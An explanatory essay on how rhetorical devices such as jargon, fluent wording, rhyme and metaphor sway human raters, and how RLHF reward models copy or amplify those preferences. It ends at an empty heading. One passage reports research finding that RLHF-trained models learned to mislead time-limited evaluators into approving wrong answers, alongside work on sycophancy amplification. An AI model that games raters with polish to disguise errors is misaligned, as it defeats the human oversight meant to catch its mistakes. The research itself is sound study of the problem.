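# Which rhetorical devices sway human raters, and how reward models inherit them

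## How does a person's judgment of an answer become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, but not to favour the more useful of two continuations. Developers therefore show people, called raters, several answers to the same prompt, record which ones they prefer, and train the model to produce answers like those. The recorded choices are called preference data. Raters respond to an answer's wording as well as its content, so phrasing that sways them can also shape the model.

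*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates jargon with two answers to the prompt "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" One answer reads, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." The other makes roughly the same point in technical language, saying that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and promotes "adipocyte lipolysis". A rater reads both and picks one. Training uses only the prompt, the winner and the loser, not the rater's reason.

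### From many choices to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned human judgments into a training signal for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs of answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on these pairs. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number that stands in for human judgment. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs this number.

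The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes it as still the usual formulation:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid turns their difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under this formula.

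Now suppose that raters see 100 pairs in which the two answers differ only in jargon, and that they pick the jargon version 55 times. If the reward model gives that version a constant bonus d, the data are most probable when sigmoid(d) = 0.55. Solving for d gives the logarithm of the odds:

d = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

The bonus for jargon is about an eleventh of the gap that corresponds to a 90% win rate. But every answer with jargon gets the bonus, good or bad, so an answer that would win 45% of the time on its merits wins 50% of the time with jargon.

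Raters can produce the same 55% in different ways. Every rater might slightly favor jargon, or nine in ten might choose at random while the tenth picks jargon every time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55). The fitted bonus is 0.20 in both cases.

Raters also disagree often; in the InstructGPT project, they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The formula treats this disagreement as noise. Random noise averages out as data accumulate, but a bias that many raters share does not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this argument about raters who work under stress. It is a hypothesis paper with no data, but the arithmetic holds for any shared bias, including one toward a way of writing. High agreement doesn't rule out such a bias, since two raters swayed by the same device will agree with each other.

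The figure of 0.20 also assumes that jargon sways raters equally on every prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies a different bias, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but its mathematics applies here too. It shows that the average reward gap follows the average of the log odds, which can differ from the overall share of choices. Suppose raters pick the jargon version 60% of the time on nine prompts in ten, and 1% of the time on the tenth, where jargon makes the answer unreadable. Overall they pick it 54% of the time, yet a reward model flexible enough to fit each prompt separately ends up with an average gap of about −0.09, slightly against jargon. The overall share of choices is therefore a good but rough guide to what a reward model will learn.

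The formula uses only differences in score. Adding five points to every answer to a given prompt changes nothing, so a score has no meaning by itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that, as a result, many different reward functions explain the same choices equally well. If jargon and accuracy usually occur together in the winning answers, the data alone cannot show which of them made those answers win.

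### From a score to the model's behaviour

Developers use a reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the reward as the policy drifted from its starting point, to keep it from maximizing the score at the expense of everything else. In best-of-N selection, which requires no further training, the language model generates N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compare the two methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, starting from the premise that the reward model is "an imperfect proxy" for what people want.

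The effect of a 0.20 reward bonus for jargon depends on how hard the training pushes, measured by β. In the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, an answer's new probability is exactly proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × reward). Suppose half of the model's answers contain jargon at the start, and jargon is unrelated to anything else the reward model scores. At β = 1, the share with jargon rises to 55%, the same as the share of raters who preferred it. It reaches 73% at β = 5 and 88% at β = 10.

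If a reward model gives jargon a bonus and four candidates differ only in jargon, best-of-N selection keeps one with jargon unless none of the four has any. When half of all candidates contain jargon, it keeps a jargon answer 94% of the time. A bonus of 0.02 has the same effect here as one of 0.20, because either breaks the tie. Real candidates differ in many other ways, so a small bonus mostly matters when their scores are otherwise close.

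Shapira and colleagues prove the general rule that optimisation makes a behaviour more common when, among the answers the model already gives, that behaviour tends to go with exceptionally high reward. Optimisation can amplify a bias only if the reward already contains it.

### When a preference for wording is a bias

A rhetorical device is a choice of wording or form that can change how readers receive a text without changing its factual content. Examples include metaphor, jargon, a confident tone, a warm opening and a numbered list. A preference for such devices is not always a fault in the rater.

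Comparing electric current to water in a pipe helps a beginner who asks what voltage is, because more voltage means more current just as more pressure means more flow. A rater who rewards the metaphor in that answer is judging well. In a reply to an engineer who asked for the rating of a fuse, the same comparison adds nothing, though it may make the reply seem more polished. In an answer that wrongly says current leaks from the end of a cut wire, the comparison does harm, because it makes the claim seem obviously true to a reader who might otherwise have found it odd.

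Rhetorical bias is a preference for a device beyond what the device adds to the usefulness or correctness of the answer. It includes preferences for devices that decorate an answer or disguise its faults, but not for devices that help explain it. Lamparth and colleagues formally define a similar idea, calling a feature spurious if the true value of the answer does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. This definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe the true value directly, and because the same feature can be useful on one prompt and add nothing on the next. Disguise is the most serious problem for training because it keeps raters from catching the errors they are there to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that evaluators with limited time approved more wrong answers after RLHF than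 before it, although their experiment does not trace the effect to any single device.

### Why raters lean on form

Raters can see an answer's style at a glance, but checking its facts takes time and money. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators verified answers to questions about misleading claims from Japanese social media. The average answer contained 11.3 claims, and verifying each from scratch cost about $7.50, or roughly $85 per answer and $170 per pair. At that price, checking a single pair for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would cost about $5.6 million. Questions about misinformation are probably harder to check than most, so this is a high estimate.

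Raters describe much faster work. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) republishes Varsha Bansal's Guardian investigation into the contractors who rate Google's AI products. One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate around 500 words per response. Another had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics with no knowledge of either. Google says these ratings help it measure its systems and "do not directly impact" its models, so the investigation is evidence of what rating work is like but provides little evidence about any particular training set.

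Under such conditions, raters are likely to replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing, which psychologists call attribute substitution. They judge whether an answer reads like a correct one instead of whether it is correct. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on human evaluation, describes a related halo effect, in which a good overall impression of a fluent text influences judgments of its truth. Raters do still respond to accuracy. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), annotators chose the more accurate answer in about 77% of the cases where they did not call a tie.

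Raters can reasonably judge an answer partly by its form. Someone who writes carefully may also have checked their work carefully, and a reader with fifteen minutes has to use whatever clues are available. This becomes a problem when a developer trains a model on those clues, because the model can then write carefully without checking its work.

Some developers now do part of the rater's checking in advance. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models verified the more objective answers first, and human annotators could see the results as they worked. Fact-checking could not help with some pairs, such as those where the user's question was vague and both answers asked for clarification, differing only in phrasing. Annotators could discard a pair when they saw no clear preference. If a dataset keeps pairs that differ only in phrasing, their labels can record only a preference about wording.

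### Changing one thing at a time

Ordinary preference data cannot isolate the effect of a single rhetorical device. Answers with jargon may also be longer or come from a stronger model, so if they win 55% of the time, the jargon, the length or the model could be the cause. Researchers can separate these effects with a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature.

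Bharadwaj and colleagues made their pairs of answers with a language model, which first rewrote an answer to add a feature and then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so any change caused by the rewriting itself should appear in both. For each of five features, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgments per pair. The researchers also gave the same kind of pairs to reward models.

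The two sentences in the exercise example are not perfectly matched. The plain one has 9 words and the technical one has 15, and only the technical one mentions the breakdown of fat. A rater who picked the technical one could have been rewarding the extra detail. Even a perfectly matched pair shows only that a device changed the rater's choice. Calling that change bias also requires knowing whether the device helped the reader, which takes another measurement, such as a test of understanding.

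### Three ways to inherit a preference

Saying that a reward model "inherits" a preference from raters can mean that it copies the preference, amplifies it, or, more loosely, learns one the raters never had.

When a reward model copies the raters' preference, the gap in reward matches the odds of their choices, as in the 0.20 example. Bharadwaj and colleagues found something close to this for lists, where reward models and people mostly chose the same version. When a reward model enlarges the preference, a mild lean in the data becomes a strong one in the scores. Answer length is the familiar example. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the longer answer wins 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets, and reward models turn this into a strong link between length and reward.

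A reward model can also acquire preferences from the base model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical preference data from two starting points, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Llama versions ranked words about achievement and ability relatively higher, while the Gemma versions did the same for words about love and friendship. Since the raters' choices were the same for both, the difference must have come from the base models. In one run it narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. The answers tested were mostly single words, so the results may not carry over to the style of a whole paragraph. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, report that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model, even when the reward models are separated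 by training data.

Telling these cases apart is hard because raters' choices vary, while a reward model scores the same answer the same way every time. If a reward model has copied a 55% lean exactly, it scores the jargon version 0.20 higher on every clean counterfactual pair. A count of wins then shows 100% for the model against 55% for people, even though the model has not enlarged the lean. A fair comparison uses the sigmoid to convert the reward gap into a probability, then compares that probability with the raters' share. Bharadwaj and colleagues count wins, so this effect may explain some of the difference they find between models and people. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because variation in raters' choices does not by itself reverse the sign of a correlation. Averaged over their five features, the correlation between a feature and the choices made was −0.12 for people and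 +0.36 for the reward model.

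## Why does text that is easy to read seem truer?

Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read and understand. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people tend to rate a statement as truer when it is easy to process, even if the ease comes from something irrelevant, such as having seen the same sentence a few days earlier. Most participants in this research judged trivia statements or student essays, not AI answers. Still, raters feel how easy an answer is to read before they check any facts, so a rater who is short of time may well rely on that feeling.

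### How ease turns into a judgment

Someone who reads "Osorno is in Chile" and has to judge whether it is true without looking it up has a rough sense of how much effort the reading takes. Schwarz (2018), in *Of Fluency, Beauty, and Truth*, calls this a metacognitive experience, meaning a feeling about one's own thinking. The sentence might be easy to read because it is short, because the type is crisp or because the reader has met the fact before, and the feeling is much the same in each case. People tend to attribute that feeling to whatever they are judging at the time, which here is the statement.

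The reader then has to decide what the ease means. Ease suggests that the fact is familiar when the reader is judging whether a statement is true, and that the author thinks clearly when the reader is judging the author's intelligence. Schwarz adds that people find things more beautiful when they are easy to perceive, so one feeling can raise several ratings at once. Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl (2013) call the two critical steps attribution (deciding where the ease came from) and interpretation (deciding what it means in context), drawing on a general model by Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013).

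People seem to learn from experience to treat ease as a sign of truth. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which participants came to associate ease with falsehood. Repeating a statement then made it seem less true to them, instead of more true, as it normally does.

### Clear print, rhyme and repetition

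In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied only the colour of the text. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements about which country a city is in, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. On a white screen, some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement feel easier to read is likely to make it seem truer.

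The effect of clear print on judged truth was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. If judgments followed a normal curve, a statement in clear print would be judged truer than one in faint print about 54% of the time. The effect may be even smaller, since Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies of colour contrast, one of them preregistered, and found no effect on judged truth. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours did make reading easier. When they pooled their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck found that the contrast effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

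Rhyme changes a sentence's wording as well as its look, so it is closer to what a language model can do. Familiar sayings are unsuitable for testing whether rhyme makes a sentence seem truer, because people already believe them. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) note that American students judge a well-known saying about opposites attracting to be more accurate than a new sentence with the same meaning. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh therefore collected 30 rhyming aphorisms that neither they nor their participants knew. According to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, they made a second version of each by replacing the last word with a synonym that did not rhyme.

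In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh asked participants to rate how accurately aphorisms described human behaviour. Participants rated rhyming originals such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as more accurate than reworded versions such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". Psychologists call this the rhyme-as-reason effect. It's hard to say how far it extends to factual claims, because an aphorism about drunkenness has no definite truth value to look up, which leaves readers little besides its sound to judge it by.

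Repetition has by far the most evidence. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. In the first experiment, in 1977, students rated sixty plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, using a seven-point scale of confidence that each statement was true. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session. Their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while the average for the others stayed level.

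Ye and colleagues combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After they corrected for a shortage of small studies with null results, repetition raised judged truth by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Assuming a normal curve, as before, a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one about 60% of the time. An earlier meta-analysis, *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), estimated the effect at between 0.39 and 0.53, depending on whether researchers compared a statement's second rating with its first or repeated statements with new ones.

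The effect was about as strong for false statements as for true ones. Knowledge offers limited protection. People who know what a kilt is can still rate "A sari is the name of the short plaid skirt worn by Scots" as truer if they have seen it before. The effect was weaker for news headlines (0.17) than for trivia statements (0.41), perhaps because readers are more wary of headlines.

Ease may not be the only reason repetition works. Ye and colleagues also discuss referential theory, which holds that repeating a statement makes it seem truer by strengthening the links between its concepts in memory. The two explanations could both be true, but referential theory gives no reason to expect smooth prose to have the same effect as a second reading. So it would be a mistake to treat 0.37 as an estimate of the effect of good style.

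Repetition could still affect ratings directly. A rater who ranks nine answers to one prompt, as some of OpenAI's contractors did, may read the same false claim in several of them, and by the last answer the claim could seem truer because it is familiar.

### Long words and the author's intelligence

Oppenheimer (2006) surveyed 110 Stanford undergraduates for *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, and 86.4% admitted having used long words in an essay to sound clever. He then ran five experiments, also on Stanford undergraduates, to test whether long words have that effect.

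| Text | What made it harder to read | Participants | Rating of easier version | Rating of harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate admission essays | Longest available synonym for every noun, verb and adjective | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Descartes, under his own name | A more complex translation | 39 in total | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Descartes, as an anonymous author | A more complex translation | (same 39) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
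| Sociology dissertation abstract | The original's long words, against shorter synonyms | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Admission essay | An ornate italic font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| Admission essay | A printer low on toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The first row shows how confidently participants would admit the applicant, on a scale from −7 to 7. The other rows show how intelligent they judged the author to be, on a scale from 1 to 7.

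Long words made authors seem less intelligent. Clumsy synonyms from the thesaurus could have caused this in the first experiment, so Oppenheimer used a thesaurus to simplify the sociology abstract instead. Readers rated the simplified version's author as 0.44 standard deviations more intelligent, when the rating should have fallen if mechanical substitution were the problem. In the font experiment, a harder-to-read font lowered the author's rating by 0.48 standard deviations without any change in wording, which suggests that ease of reading is at least part of the cause.

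The individual results are fairly weak. Oppenheimer reports a p-value below 0.05 for the difference among the versions of the admission essays, but his F statistic (2.46, with 2 and 70 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. The correlation between complexity and rating, −0.24, is just significant at the usual threshold. The Descartes and font experiments are significant only on a one-sided test. But the first four experiments all had effects in the same direction, so they are more convincing together than individually.

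Oppenheimer also warns against treating the result as a rule about all long words. He tested needless complexity, and sometimes the long word is the precise one. Experts may find jargon easy to read and take its absence as a sign that the author is an outsider. There is also evidence that people rate complex AI answers slightly higher. This seems to conflict with his finding, and a later section discusses it.

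### Noticing where the ease comes from

The low-toner experiment reversed the pattern. Participants who read streaky text, which was obviously caused by the printer, rated the applicant 1.09 standard deviations more intelligent than those who read a clean copy did. Oppenheimer's explanation is that they tried to discount the difficulty and overcorrected. The experiment had 27 participants, so the size of the reversal is very uncertain, but the result fits the idea that ease of reading affects judgments only when readers attribute it to the text.

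Rhyme shows a similar pattern. In the second condition of a study described by Colby College, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh told participants to judge only the accuracy of the claim, not its poetic form, and participants then rated the rhyming aphorisms markedly lower.

An instruction to "ignore style" might work equally well for raters of AI answers when the device is as easy to spot as a rhyme. Readers can identify a rhyme and judge the sentence without it, but they can't easily identify what makes a paragraph read smoothly. General warnings have a poor record too. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, telling people that some statements might be false did not significantly reduce the effect of repetition, whether the warning came before the first reading or before the test.

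When people judged truth at the first reading, repetition raised their later truth ratings by only 0.10 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The increase was 0.42 when the first task had nothing to do with truth. Raters who judge accuracy straight away might therefore be less vulnerable to this effect than raters who give only an overall preference, though the protection seems to fade after about two days.

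Making answers harder to read is not a promising way to get raters to check them. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues reported in 2007 that people solved more trick questions when the font was hard to read, supposedly because the difficulty made them think more carefully. But Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect.

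### Is ease a fair clue to truth?

Ease led people into error in these experiments because researchers chose the colours and the repeated statements so that ease had no connection with truth. Outside the laboratory, the two may be connected. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that people are justified in using ease as a cue to truth if most of the statements they meet are true. They rely on a reliable-process account of justification, in which a belief is justified when the process behind it usually produces true beliefs.

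The argument uses Bayes' theorem:

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / P(easy)

Ease of reading is evidence of truth whenever true statements are more likely than false ones to feel easy. This can happen when readers have already met more of the true statements. For example, a reader might judge 100 true and 100 false statements, having already met 40 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones. If every statement the reader has met feels easy, and so do 20% of the rest, then 52 true statements and 28 false ones feel easy. An easy statement therefore has a 65% chance of being true, compared with 40% for a hard one. A reader who judges easy statements true and hard ones false would do better than chance without spending extra time.

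Greifeneder and colleagues make a similar case for trusting ease, asking why people would have come to rely on it so often if it generally misled them. They add that attribution and interpretation can help keep such judgments accurate, because a reader who notices that something irrelevant is making a text easy or hard to read can discount it, as the low-toner participants did.

The defence depends on what the reader has seen before. If the reader in the example had seen 10 of the true statements and 40 of the false ones, an easy statement would have only a 35% chance of being true. Someone who gets most of their information from an unreliable source will find its claims easy to read and will be wrong to treat that ease as a sign of truth.

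Using ease to judge truth also depends on unfamiliar statements being harder to read than familiar ones, and a fluent writer can remove that difference. If good editing makes 90% of the unfamiliar statements feel easy instead of 20%, the earlier reader, who has met mostly true statements, will find 94 true and 91 false statements easy. The chance that an easy statement is true then falls to 51%. If all 200 feel easy, the chance is 50%, the same as before the reader read anything. A rater comparing answers from a modern language model is in nearly this position, because the model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones.

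Raters could keep preferring easier text even when ease is no longer a useful cue. Wänke and Hansen (2015) discuss relative fluency, the idea that a text's ease matters in comparison with other texts or with what the reader expected. If that is right, two very readable answers can still differ enough in ease to sway a rater who sees them side by side. The evidence for this idea is mixed. In some experiments, repeated statements seemed truer only when they appeared with new ones, but Aktepe and Heck found that a sudden switch from faint to clear print did not change how true people judged statements to be.

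### Two tests on AI text

Two papers from 2026 measured how people react when a language model makes a text smoother. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite 3,000 passages from natural language processing papers, with prompts such as "Please polish the following text". Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 of the originals with their rewrites, without being told which was which. Two researchers judged each pair.

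The researchers rated the rewrites 0.38 standard deviations clearer and 0.26 more exciting, but barely more trustworthy, with a difference of 0.10 that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). So a text can become a good deal clearer without becoming much more trusted, at least among experts judging work in their own field. Trust did not fall either, although the model often removed references, which are among the few things in a paragraph that help a reader check it.

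The rewrites also tended to use longer and more complex words than the originals, which is hard to reconcile with Oppenheimer's results. They seemed clearer anyway, so word length is a poor substitute for asking readers how easy a text was. Miletić and Falk did not test the reason. Perhaps these readers found words like "utilize" easy because they see them every day, or perhaps better-organised sentences made up for the longer words.

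Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, set readability against faithfulness. Their 306 participants, nearly all native English speakers, thought they were testing a system that translated English into Chinese and back, but the researchers had prepared every output in advance. ChatGPT paraphrased each source to make it easy to read, and a researcher then revised the paraphrase to create a second version that restored what the first had simplified or left out. Half of the sources were simple stories and half were passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words. Each participant read two texts of one kind, with the source on screen, and rated the overall quality of each translation from 1 to 7.

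For the simple stories, the faithful version scored 5.85 and the more readable one 5.27, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations. Participants who saw the faithful version also trusted the system more. For Marcus Aurelius, the scores were nearly the same, at 5.23 and 5.21, even though automatic measures of similarity showed that the readable version had lost a great deal. Its overlap with the source in content words was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.45 for the faithful version.

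If ease of reading alone determined ratings, the more readable version would have won, and it never did. People who could follow the source rewarded faithfulness. With Aurelius, they may have missed the omissions, or they may have noticed them and thought the easier reading was worth the loss. A single rating of overall quality can't show which. The confidence interval also includes a difference of about 0.4 points in either direction.

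The design has other weaknesses. Mao and colleagues collected ratings of the two versions in separate periods, so the groups of raters may have differed in ways unrelated to the text, such as how used they were to AI. They also had only two texts of each kind, which differed in genre and age as well as difficulty. Each participant saw only one version, and the omissions might be easier to spot in a side-by-side comparison, like those used to collect preference data. If the omissions are just as hard to spot there, raters' choices on difficult sources would not train a reward model to prefer the translation that kept more of the meaning. Mao and colleagues suggest asking raters to judge readability and faithfulness separately.

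## Do metaphors and other figures of speech make text more convincing?

A metaphor describes one thing, called its target, in terms of another, called its source. In "crime is a virus", the target is crime and the source is disease. Metaphors are hard to avoid. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) estimates that they make up as much as 10–20% of natural discourse. On average, a metaphorical message persuades people slightly better than a literal one. Most of the evidence is about how far readers come to agree with a message, and is of little use for judging how good they think the writing is.

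### How large is the effect?

In *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, Sopory and Dillard (2002) pooled experiments that compared metaphorical messages with literal ones. They found a correlation of 0.07 between using metaphor and attitude change, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Assuming a normal curve, as before, a person who read the metaphorical version of a message would end up more persuaded than a person who read the literal version about 54% of the time. Experiments from 2001 to 2015 give a similar correlation of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.12), or about 55%.

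Sopory and Dillard found a much larger correlation, 0.42, under the best conditions, when the message used a single, unextended metaphor early on and the metaphor was new to the audience but had a familiar target. At that correlation, a reader of the metaphorical version would be more persuaded than a reader of the literal version 74% of the time. But Sopory and Dillard tested seven possible influences on the effect, and combining the most favourable values of several will include some lucky results along with the real ones.

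Across 91 experiments on politics with 34,783 participants, metaphors had an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which means that a person who saw the metaphorical version would be more persuaded than a person who saw the comparison version about 53% of the time. This average combines two kinds of experiment. In 55 of them, researchers changed a few words, for example by describing a political dispute as a "battle", and the effect was 0.04 standard deviations, or 51% of the time. In the other 36, the whole message treated its subject as something else, such as an election as a race, with or without racing vocabulary, and the effect was 0.22 standard deviations. The larger effect partly reflects a change of content, because a news story about who is ahead in the polls reports different facts from one about the candidates' policies. The effect of changing a few words is closer to the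 effect of a rhetorical device as defined earlier.

Word-level metaphors shifted beliefs, such as who is to blame for a problem, by 0.27 standard deviations, but shifted attitudes, such as support for a policy, by only 0.03. The estimate for beliefs comes from just 16 experiments, and its confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.48. If the difference is real, it matters for AI answers, which explain causes more often than they ask readers to support something.

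Weak effects like metaphor's are common in persuasion research. Across 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants, researchers have examined 30 choices a persuader might face, such as whether to tell a story or give statistics. The median correlation with persuasion is 0.10. For 28 of the 30 choices, the range that should contain 95% of future results includes effects in both directions, so which option is more persuasive can vary from one study to the next. Narrowing the question to particular audiences or kinds of message adds little. The largest of 337 averages, each drawn from at least ten results, is 0.32. Sopory and Dillard's estimate of 0.42 is higher, which is another reason to doubt it.

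### Why might a metaphor persuade?

Sopory and Dillard found almost no support for the explanation that metaphors persuade by making the writer seem more credible. Metaphor use had a correlation of −0.01 with judgments of the writer's competence and −0.02 with judgments of character. Writers who used metaphors seemed slightly more dynamic (0.06).

Metaphors might also work because readers enjoy making sense of them and transfer the enjoyment to the message, or because making sense of them leaves readers less attention for objections. Sopory and Dillard found most support for a different explanation, that a metaphor organises a message by giving readers a structure for its arguments. This would explain why early metaphors work better, since a structure helps most with what comes after it. Pleasure could explain the advantage of new metaphors but doesn't obviously explain the advantage of early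 ones. Processing fluency may also play a part, if a comparison to something familiar makes an argument easier to follow.

This support is indirect because it comes from comparing experiments that differed in many ways. One set of experiments that varied the position of a metaphor provides more direct evidence.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city, and half read that it was "a virus infecting" the city. One later verb also differed, but the crime statistics were identical. Students then wrote what the city should do. Of those who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The others mostly proposed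 social reform, such as better schools.

Four further experiments, all online, tested how the effect arises:

| What changed | Beast: chose enforcement | Virus: chose enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Only one word differed between the reports | 71% | 54% |
| Participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus", then read a report without the metaphor | 64% | 65% |
| Participants chose an issue to investigate; metaphor in the first sentence | 40% | 22% |
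| The same task; metaphor in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

Merely thinking about beasts made no difference, and neither did a metaphor at the end of the report. Both results fit the idea that a metaphor shapes how people take in the information that follows it.

Only 3% of the students marked the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, while most chose the statistics. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the same researchers found an effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read. If this is right, asking raters to explain their choices would not reveal a metaphor's influence. But the 3% figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because a student could know that the metaphor mattered and still think the statistics mattered more.

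Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that these experiments had no literal version for comparison. They added one, "Crime is a problem", and tried removing other metaphors from the report, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". In four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, they found no effect of the metaphor. The first three were too small to detect a weak effect reliably, but the fourth had 1,026 participants. Participants ranked five policies, and 53% of those who read about a beast put an enforcement policy first, compared with 55% for the virus and 56% for the literal version. In the two experiments that measured opinions beforehand, reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whichever version they read.

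Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that the meaning of one of the five policies had changed. The policy combined neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach, and both teams had counted it as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated it 59 in 2011, but a new sample rated it 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, they found the effect in the data from the largest of the four failed experiments. However, recoding data after a disappointing result could let researchers favour the coding that gives the result they want, and the 2011 rating came from only 35 people. Their new experiment is better evidence. It found the effect again with 521 participants, leaving out the disputed policy and offering only street patrols or school reform.

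Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, reported a successful replication with 115 participants, but the result depends on how they analysed the answers. After excluding the 26% that mixed enforcement and reform equally, they found the effect with a one-sided p-value of 0.034, or about 0.07 on the more usual two-sided test. The effect was not significant when they included the mixed answers, as the original study had. FORRT's entry on *Metaphors We Think With* in an online atlas of replications lists this study as a success, based on its abstract.

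The choice of metaphor probably influences which solution people favour, but by less than the original 18 percentage points. This doesn't show that metaphors make a text more convincing, because the experiments compared one metaphor with another, and the ones that included a literal version found no difference. They do suggest that an AI answer that opens by calling crime a beast might make its later recommendation of more police seem like the natural conclusion. A rater could then prefer it to an equally good answer whose opening didn't set up its recommendation, though nobody in these experiments judged such a pair.

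### Vivid language and rhetorical questions

Metaphor is one way to make a message vivid, along with concrete words, personal stories and pictures. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vivid messages changed attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than dull ones. Without outliers, the figure fell to 0.17, which is close to the effect of metaphor. Many of the experiments used pictures or testimonials, so even 0.17 may overstate the effect of changing only the wording.

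Vivid language can also make text less convincing. In one experiment, listeners agreed less with a recorded editorial when its language was concrete than when it was abstract. The researchers suggested that the vivid material had distracted listeners from the argument.

Blondé and Girandola also describe two experiments in which people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but the vivid messages didn't change their attitudes more than less vivid ones did. This matters for preference data because raters report what they think of an answer, and nobody checks whether it changed their minds. A device that persuades no one might still help an answer win comparisons if raters believe that good writing is vivid.

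Rhetorical questions are among the 30 persuasive choices discussed above, whose average correlations with persuasion range from about zero to 0.29. Even if rhetorical questions average near the top of that range, results for most of the 30 vary so much that a writer could not count on a question working better than a statement.

### Which figures do language models use?

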